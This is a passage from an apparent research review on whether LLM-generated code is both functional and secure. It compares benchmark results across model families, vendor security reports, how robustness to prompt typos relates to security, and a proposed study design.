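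The average was about 0.70 for each model, but it varied between weaknesses. Sternfeld and colleagues grouped the weaknesses by how they are usually fixed. *Input-handling* flaws are fixed by checking or converting untrusted data before it reaches a dangerous operation. *Secure-defaults* flaws need a safer value, such as a longer encryption key. The table shows four of the nine weaknesses in each group.

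| Input handling | AUC | Secure defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 0.857 | Weak AES encryption | 0.761 |
| Command injection | 0.830 | File permissions | 0.728 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | Weak RSA encryption | 0.684 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak DSA signatures | 0.584 |
| **Mean of all nine** | **0.753** | **Mean of all nine** | **0.674** |

The input-handling weakness has a higher AUC than the secure-defaults weakness in 68 of the 81 possible pairs. A Mann–Whitney test, which is based on this count, gives a p-value of 0.009.

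Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model makes the two kinds of decision at different times. A guard changes the shape of a function, so the model has to plan for it before it starts writing. A key length is one number in a call that otherwise stays the same, so the choice can depend on the probabilities at a single token. That would help explain how code can work reliably and still be insecure. A program with a 1024-bit key encrypts and decrypts correctly, so a functional test gives the same result whichever key length the model writes.

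Two exceptions fit this reading. Weak AES encryption takes several new statements to repair and has the highest AUC in its group. XPath injection, an attack on queries to XML documents, takes a small local change to repair and has the lowest AUC among the input-handling flaws. Siddiq and colleagues also found differences by type of repair. When they asked models to fix their own code, the models rarely replaced an insecure call where the fix required it.

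However, the researchers assigned the weaknesses to groups by hand, so the p-value overstates the evidence if they already knew the scores. The probes also predicted function and security together. When Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes to predict function alone, input handling again had the higher mean AUC (0.731 against 0.675), so the original probes may partly detect that a prompt is too damaged to produce working code. Training a probe only on working programs would show whether it can also detect something specific to security.

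A low AUC also does not prove that the outcome is determined late. These programs were generated at temperature 0, where the prompt fixes nearly all of the output, so the outcome was already determined when the model finished processing the prompt. The low AUC means only that a simple classifier could not predict the outcome from one layer at one position.

Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing their explanation by training probes on hidden states *during* generation. If they are right, these probes should predict secure-defaults flaws much better than the existing ones do, while the results for input handling should barely change. A positive result would support intervening at particular tokens to prevent unsafe defaults. For missing guards, it might be possible to give a warning before any code exists, but with an AUC of 0.753, such a warning would rank about one in four pairs of prompts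 in the wrong order.

### How the gap has moved

If working code were automatically secure, the gap between how often code works and how often it is secure should shrink as models improve. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested this with 32 models from seven families. Google's and OpenAI's models are proprietary, while anyone can download the weights of those from Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The researchers took three successive releases from each family, plus the smaller, cheaper models that some developers also offer. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of CWEval's 119 tasks, without being told to write secure code. The total was 380,800 programs, including reused results for four older models.

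Their main measure is the *functionality-security gap*, the functional pass rate minus the secure-and-functional rate. With one attempt per task, it is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. The table shows the change in the gap for each family's flagship since the first release, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the gap narrowed.

| Family | Second release | Third release |
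|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −20.5 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | −1.1 | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | +0.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | −1.4 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Google | −6.5 | −2.7 |

In every family, the newest flagship wrote more programs that were both secure and working than the first flagship did. Yet no family closed the gap, which at the third release ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six of the seven changes at the third release, all but Google's, are statistically significant at the researchers' 5% threshold. With a Bonferroni correction for seven families, only the changes for OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen remain significant.

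The gap can also hide progress, because it depends on how much code works at all. If F is the functional pass rate and S the secure share of working code, then

secure-and-functional rate = F × S,

gap = F × (1 − S).

Google's flagship improved from F = 69% to F = 94% between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap stayed at around 30 points, so a developer who sends both models 100 requests gets almost as many working but insecure programs from the newer one. But S rose from about 55% to about 70%, which means a working program from the newer model is more likely to be secure.

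The researchers also calculated the gap for 50 attempts per task, where it measures how often a model produces at least one working program but no secure one. At the second release, this gap widened by 7.4 points for Qwen, 4.2 for Z.ai and 3.6 for Moonshot, although their single-attempt gaps hardly changed. On some tasks, those models had apparently lost the ability to find a secure solution.

Other results show that security can change when function does not. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote nearly as much working code as the larger V4 Pro, but less of it was secure. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses the study examined in detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated a flaw in which a program runs a user's text as code, but the flaw returned in code from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

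Log injection remained near its maximum rate in all model families at every release. HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker uses line breaks to control part of a web server's reply, also remained near its maximum rate, except in OpenAI's models. More than half of GPT-5's working solutions to that task were secure, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost some of this gain. Memorised CWEval solutions could exaggerate the newer models' progress, but they would not explain the setbacks or the two persistent weaknesses.

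Santos de Moura and colleagues discuss earlier work with the same benchmark that found progress in GPT and Claude but not in Llama, the only family with downloadable weights it covered. The wider comparison does not support a general divide between proprietary and downloadable models. All five downloadable families narrowed the gap by the researchers' threshold, while the proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap about as wide as Llama 4 Scout's.

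### What security companies measured

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, has tested new models on the same 80 tasks since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes five tasks for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. The prompts do not mention security, and the company's own static analyser checks the results.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier. Almost all the code had valid syntax, and Veracode concludes that functional and secure output are "fully separate". The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because code with valid syntax may still fail to do what the developer asked.

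In October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode compared the 73% with a previous high of 68%, GPT-5.5's score in July. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini, so the best score rose by only one point in a year, or about one task out of 80.

The results for individual weaknesses also changed much less than the average. The 2025 figures come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the October 2026 figures come from Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026).

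| Weakness | 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 85.6% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12% | 12.6% |

In cross-site scripting, a web page includes text from a user without making it harmless, so the text can run as code in another visitor's browser. Vonk notes that modern web frameworks often make such text harmless by default, whereas preventing log injection requires following user input through the whole program. That could explain why only the results for cross-site scripting improved noticeably between July and October.

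Vonk also found that the four October figures average 50.4%, not 62%, and that Veracode does not explain the difference. The July figures average about 49%, so by this measure security improved by roughly one point between the two reports instead of six. Veracode also tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so some of the increase in the headline average may come from the choice of models. The log-injection result is more convincing because models nearly always failed to prevent log injection in tests with both Veracode's analyser and CWEval's attacks on running programs.

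A test by Kabanov in July 2026 did check whether the code worked. Between 83% and 95% of the programs from each of four models passed the functional tests, but only 24% to 36% were also secure, so well over half of each model's working code was insecure. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, paid for the test.

### Do models that work more often write safer code?

On CWEval, models that write more working code also tend to score higher on function and security together. The five models that Sternfeld and colleagues tested show the pattern before any changes to the prompts. The percentages are unweighted averages over the benchmark's five languages:

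| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 69.0% | 44.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 57.7% | 27.5% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.4% | 35.4% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 48.5% | 27.2% | 56% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 44.4% | 21.8% | 49% |

The correlation between the "works" column and the joint score is about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because only working programs can count toward the joint score. Suppose that for each of two models, 60% of the working programs are secure. If the first model solves 50% of its tasks and the second solves 90%, their joint scores are 30% and 54%. A developer who keeps only working code runs the same risk with either model, even though the second model's higher score makes it look safer.

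Dividing by the functional pass rate removes this advantage. The correlation between the "works" column and the secure share is only about 0.5, which could easily arise by chance with five models.

The association can reflect more than arithmetic, however. In Kadam's SusVibes results, ranking the six models by the share of their working code that was secure gave almost the same order as ranking them by how often their code worked. Google's flagships also improved on both measures from one generation to the next. Better models may have more knowledge of safe libraries, or their developers may have trained them more on security.

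There are exceptions even among recent models. Gemini 3.7 Flash matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of code that was both working and secure, but the gap between that rate and its overall rate of working code was 4.8 points narrower. It therefore wrote less working code than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a larger share of that code was secure. All these comparisons use fixed prompts, so they relate security to how often code works, not to robustness to prompt changes.

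## Are the more robust models also the more secure ones?

The best direct evidence comes from Sternfeld and colleagues, who tested five models with altered prompts, and it is mixed. Studies that cover more models either measure only robustness or only security, or relate security to general programming ability rather than to robustness.

### Five models under altered prompts

Qwen3-Coder-30B was the most robust of the three main models. On average, altered prompts spoiled a smaller fraction of its results than of CodeLlama-70B's or DeepSeek-Coder-33B's. It also had the highest secure-and-functional rate in all five languages, and 65% of its working code was secure, compared with 48% and 49% for the other two. This is only weak evidence that robustness and security go together, because if they were unrelated, the most robust of three models would still have a one-in-three chance of being the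 most secure.

The two models in the follow-up test show the opposite pattern. gpt-oss-120b tended to be more fragile than Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which has about one fortieth as many parameters. Yet gpt-oss had the higher secure-and-functional rate in three of the five languages:

| Language | gpt-oss: works and is secure | Qwen2.5: works and is secure | gpt-oss: secure share of working code | Qwen2.5: secure share of working code |
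|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32.3% | 12.9% | 77% | 57% |
| C++ | 47.6% | 14.3% | 62% | 27% |
| Go | 10.5% | 21.1% | 50% | 80% |
| JavaScript | 30.4% | 43.5% | 64% | 67% |
| Python | 56.0% | 44.0% | 70% | 58% |

These percentages are based on very few programs. In Go, gpt-oss wrote four working programs, two of them secure, while Qwen2.5 wrote five, four of them secure. Across all languages, the percentages correspond to 43 secure programs out of 64 working ones for gpt-oss (67%) and 32 out of 57 for Qwen2.5 (56%). If the two models' working programs were equally likely to be secure, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in four.

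The C results also can't be compared with those of the three main models. Judging by the percentages, they appear to cover 31 tasks, compared with only 20 for the main models. The extra tasks are probably CWEval's memory-safety tasks, on which Santos de Moura and colleagues found the lowest vulnerability rates.

If the difference between gpt-oss and Qwen2.5 is real, it disproves the claim that a more robust model is always more secure. It doesn't rule out a general tendency, but five models are too few to establish one. A rank correlation would be significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings matched completely or were exact opposites, and swapping two neighbouring models would raise the p-value to 8%. We also don't have a full robustness ranking, because the follow-up test left out one of the three kinds of change.

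### A weak model has little to lose

Relative losses can make a weak model look robust. Imagine that two models each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure, original prompts | 10 | 60 |
| Lost when the prompts change | 1 | 12 |
| Relative loss | 10% | 20% |
| Still works and is secure | 9 | 48 |

The weak model's score falls less in both relative and absolute terms, but a developer would get more than five times as many good programs from the strong one. The drop is smaller because the weak model's score is already so low that it can hardly fall, which is known as a floor effect.

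The two relative losses also cover different tasks. The ten tasks the weak model solves are probably easy ones, where a typo does little harm. The strong model may still solve all ten and lose 12 harder ones that the weak model never solved. Comparing only the tasks that both models solve would remove this mismatch.

The comparison is also unreliable because the numbers are small. The weak model had one loss in ten, so the 95% confidence interval for its true loss rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. That range includes the strong model's entire interval of about 11% to 32%, so we can't tell which model is more robust.

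Sternfeld and colleagues raise a similar point about Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Few alterations changed only the security of its code, which they attribute partly to its low starting score. In C++, for instance, it solved 3 of 21 tasks securely, so a typo in the prompt could make at most three secure programs insecure.

### Ability may raise both scores

Even a strong correlation across many models would not show that robustness causes security, because general ability may raise both.

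There is good evidence that more capable models tend to be more robust. When Rabbi and colleagues used HumanEval's original tests, the two strongest models solved 53% to 65% of the tasks, depending on the language, but failed 29% to 49% of those when the docstring changed. The four weakest solved 2% to 16% and failed 43% to 90% of those after the change. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code* (2024) also reports that larger models were generally more robust to simple handmade changes. However, gpt-oss was fragile, so the pattern does not always hold.

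The link between ability and security is weaker. Mou and colleagues report HumanEval scores for 20 models and the share of each model's programs that were secure. The rank correlation between the two is 0.59. Qwen2-7B solved more than twice as many HumanEval problems as Qwen1.5-7B, but its share of secure programs was 9 percentage points lower.

Mou and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B on CodeAlpaca, a general set of programming instructions and answers, which raised its HumanEval score from 14.5% to 20.3%. On their 270 more complex scenarios, however, the share of secure programs fell from 58.9% to 49.6%. Training the same model on code selected for security raised the share to 76.3%, with hardly any change in the HumanEval score.

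The second result may be too favourable, because the same judge model selected the training code and scored the output, and the experiment included no functional tests. Still, it suggests that the content of the training data can matter more for security than general programming skill.

### An early sign of the opposite

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) tested seven Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT models in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* and found that those that were better at coding suggested insecure code more often. They suspected that models that are better at learning patterns also learn more insecure coding practices from their training data.

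The way they measured coding ability could have produced this result. They started from insecure lines in open-source projects and asked a model either to continue the code just before such a line or to write similar code from a description. They then scored the answer with BLEU, which measures how closely one text matches another, by comparing it with the original code, including the weakness.

Suppose the original program calls `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. A model that writes the same call fails the security check but gets a higher quality score than a model that writes a safe copy, because the score, BLEU, measures how closely the output matches the original. Models with higher quality scores could therefore look less secure simply because they reproduced the original more faithfully. Bhatt and colleagues ran no functional tests that could have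 corrected for this.

Later tests that ran the code showed the opposite trend. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, the newest flagship models did better than the first ones on function and security together, though they did worse on some individual security weaknesses. The early result is therefore no longer a good reason to expect more capable models to be less secure overall.

### Does recognising flaws help to avoid them?

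Mou and colleagues propose a different predictor of security, the model's ability to recognise vulnerabilities in existing code. They gave 531 programs to each of the 20 models and asked whether each program was vulnerable and, if so, which type of weakness it had.

The yes-or-no question was useless as a measure of skill because 477 of the 531 programs were vulnerable. A model that answers "vulnerable" every time has 100% recall and a 94.64% F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Qwen1.5-14B and ChatGLM3-6B both got exactly these scores, and no other model did better.

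Naming the type of weakness was harder and separated the models more clearly. Mou and colleagues conclude that models worse at this task tend to write more vulnerable code. In their data, the rank correlation between the classification score and the share of secure programs is 0.43. With 20 models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

General ability could explain this correlation as well. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related once a third is taken into account:

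r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

The share of secure programs has a rank correlation of 0.43 with the classification score and 0.59 with the HumanEval score, and the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.75 with each other. After controlling for HumanEval score, the correlation between the share of secure programs and the classification score is about −0.03, so among models of equal programming ability, those better at naming weaknesses did not write safer code. This estimate is rough because there are only 20 models, but it removes most of the support for the ability to name weaknesses as a separate predictor.

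The training experiment also gives little support to the idea that recognizing vulnerabilities helps a model write secure code. When Mou and colleagues added examples of vulnerability detection to the secure training code, the model wrote secure programs for only two more of their 324 scenarios. The gain was four scenarios when the training data also included general programming data. The same detection examples helped much more with repairing known flaws, raising the repair rate from 11.7% to 31.5% in the version with general programming data.

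Newer models might allow a fairer test, because their skill at writing code is less closely linked to their skill at detecting vulnerabilities. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) scored 26 models on both in *TREAT*, and the correlation was only about 0.2. *TREAT* also includes a robustness test, in which the models' performance fell by an average of 14.1%, but that test involves predicting the output of existing programs that have been altered. *TREAT* doesn't measure the security of the code that models write, so it can't answer the main question either.

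### Training for robustness

Comparing different models always leaves some doubt about whether robustness is the cause of any difference in security. A more informative experiment would be to make one model more robust and see whether its code becomes more secure. Researchers have done the first half of this experiment.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, introduced CREME, which makes a small change to a model's weights. It needs only one prompt and an altered version on which the model does worse. In one example, "modulo" became "mmodulo" and "numerics" became "numerixs", and CodeLlama-7B calculated n × 2 instead of 2 to the power of n. CREME then works as follows:

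1. It runs the model on the altered prompt but, at one layer, replaces the hidden states with those from the original prompt. It repeats this for every layer.
2. It selects the layer where the replacement restores the most correct code.
3. It adjusts one set of weights in that layer so that the altered prompt produces nearly the same hidden states as the original.

The adjustment minimises

L = MSE(h_altered, h_original) + λ · MSE(h_new, h_original),

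where MSE is the average squared difference between two hidden states. The first term pulls the state for the altered prompt towards the original one. In the second, h_new is the state for the original prompt after the edit, so this term discourages changes to how the model handles clean prompts. The weight λ was 0.1.

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested CREME on two models with 7 billion parameters, using tasks where altering the prompt cut the pass rate by at least 30 percentage points. They edited a model using one task and tested it on the others. On average, the pass rate for altered prompts rose by 63% in relative terms. For CodeLlama on HumanEval prompts with two typos, the rate rose from 22.0% to 30.4%, still far below the 60.0% for the original prompts. Scores on original prompts changed by less than one point.

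Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with ordinary training in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. They trained six base models on 33 datasets each, producing 198 models. One dataset was clean, and the others contained typos, synonyms, changes of tense and similar alterations. Compared with clean training, training on altered prompts usually reduced the relative loss by about 4% to 6% but also lowered pass@1 by about 1% to 3%.

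This experiment came close to testing security as well. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues used SafeCoder's training framework and listed SQL injection among the flaws an attacker might cause by altering a prompt. But they were studying functional robustness, so they left out SafeCoder's security data and tested the models only on HumanEval and MBPP. Testing security with one program per CWEval task from each of the 198 models would add only 23,562 programs. However, the models have at most 7 billion parameters, so many of them would probably write few secure programs even with unaltered prompts, leaving few that altered prompts could make insecure.

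### How much could such training improve security?

CREME makes a model treat an altered prompt more like the original, so its effect on security should depend on how secure the code from the original prompt is. In the archive example, it might restore the guard that DeepSeek-Coder dropped after a typo. In the user-ID example, it might remove the check that Qwen3-Coder left out for the original prompt but added for altered ones.

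The average effect has a limit. Let v_original and v_altered be the vulnerability rates of working code for the two kinds of prompt, and let g be the share of the gap between them that the training closes. The new rate for altered prompts is

v_new = v_original + (1 − g)(v_altered − v_original).

Suppose a model writes insecure code for 40% of original prompts and 44% of altered ones. In its main test, CREME closed an average of about 37% of the gap in functional correctness. If it did the same for security, the rate for altered prompts would fall from 44% to about 42.5%. Even closing the gap completely would lower it only to 40%, the rate for the original prompts.

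The gap may also be very small to begin with. In the experiment on clear and vague requests, Wang and colleagues found that average vulnerability rates barely changed when they reworded the prompts. Training that only makes a model more consistent would then barely improve the average, though it could still prevent some of the individual flips. For a larger gain, the training would also have to make the code for the original prompts safer.

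### The missing study

A study that could settle the matter would measure functional robustness and security in the same models, with enough models to detect a moderate correlation. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the 5% level, the approximate number needed is

n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This gives 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Models from one family resemble each other, so in practice the study would need more, or it would have to take family into account.

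The main comparison could work like this:

1. Take at least 30 current models from several families, and tasks that are unlikely to be in their training data.
2. Write ten variants of each prompt, and have people check that the meaning is unchanged.
3. Generate 20 programs for each original prompt and each variant.
4. Run functional and security tests on every program. Warnings from an analyser are not enough, since PromSec looked robust by that measure in the audit by Tessa and colleagues even though many of its programs were broken.
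5. Calculate functional robustness from one half of the tasks and the secure share of working code from the other half. A few unusually easy tasks then can't raise both scores.
6. Calculate the partial correlation between the two, using a separate programming benchmark to control for ability.

With 20 programs per wording, the researchers can also estimate how much of the variation is due to chance. For one task, the variance caused by the wording is approximately

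V_wording = Var(p) − average of p(1 − p) / (n − 1),

where p is the share of programs that pass under each wording and n is the number of programs per wording. Suppose the pass rates average 50% and have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a variance of 0.0225. Sampling noise accounts for about 0.012 of this. The remaining 0.010 or so corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points, so roughly a third of the apparent spread is noise.

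With 119 tasks, as in CWEval, and 32 models, the design requires 837,760 programs, only about 20% more than the roughly 700,000 that Sternfeld and colleagues generated. Cost should not be an obstacle either. Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 95,200 programs with eight proprietary models within a budget of $600. At the same average price, running those eight models in this design would cost about $1,300.

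The second part of the study would test whether making a model more robust also makes its code more secure. Researchers would train one copy of a model on altered prompts and another on the original prompts, with the same answers and the same amount of training, then run the security tests on both. If the first copy writes safer code even for the original prompts, robustness training improves security. If its results for altered prompts only move closer to those for the originals, the training has made the model more consistent but not more secure overall. If the training makes the model more robust but leaves security unchanged, any correlation between robustness and security across models probably has another cause, such as general ability.
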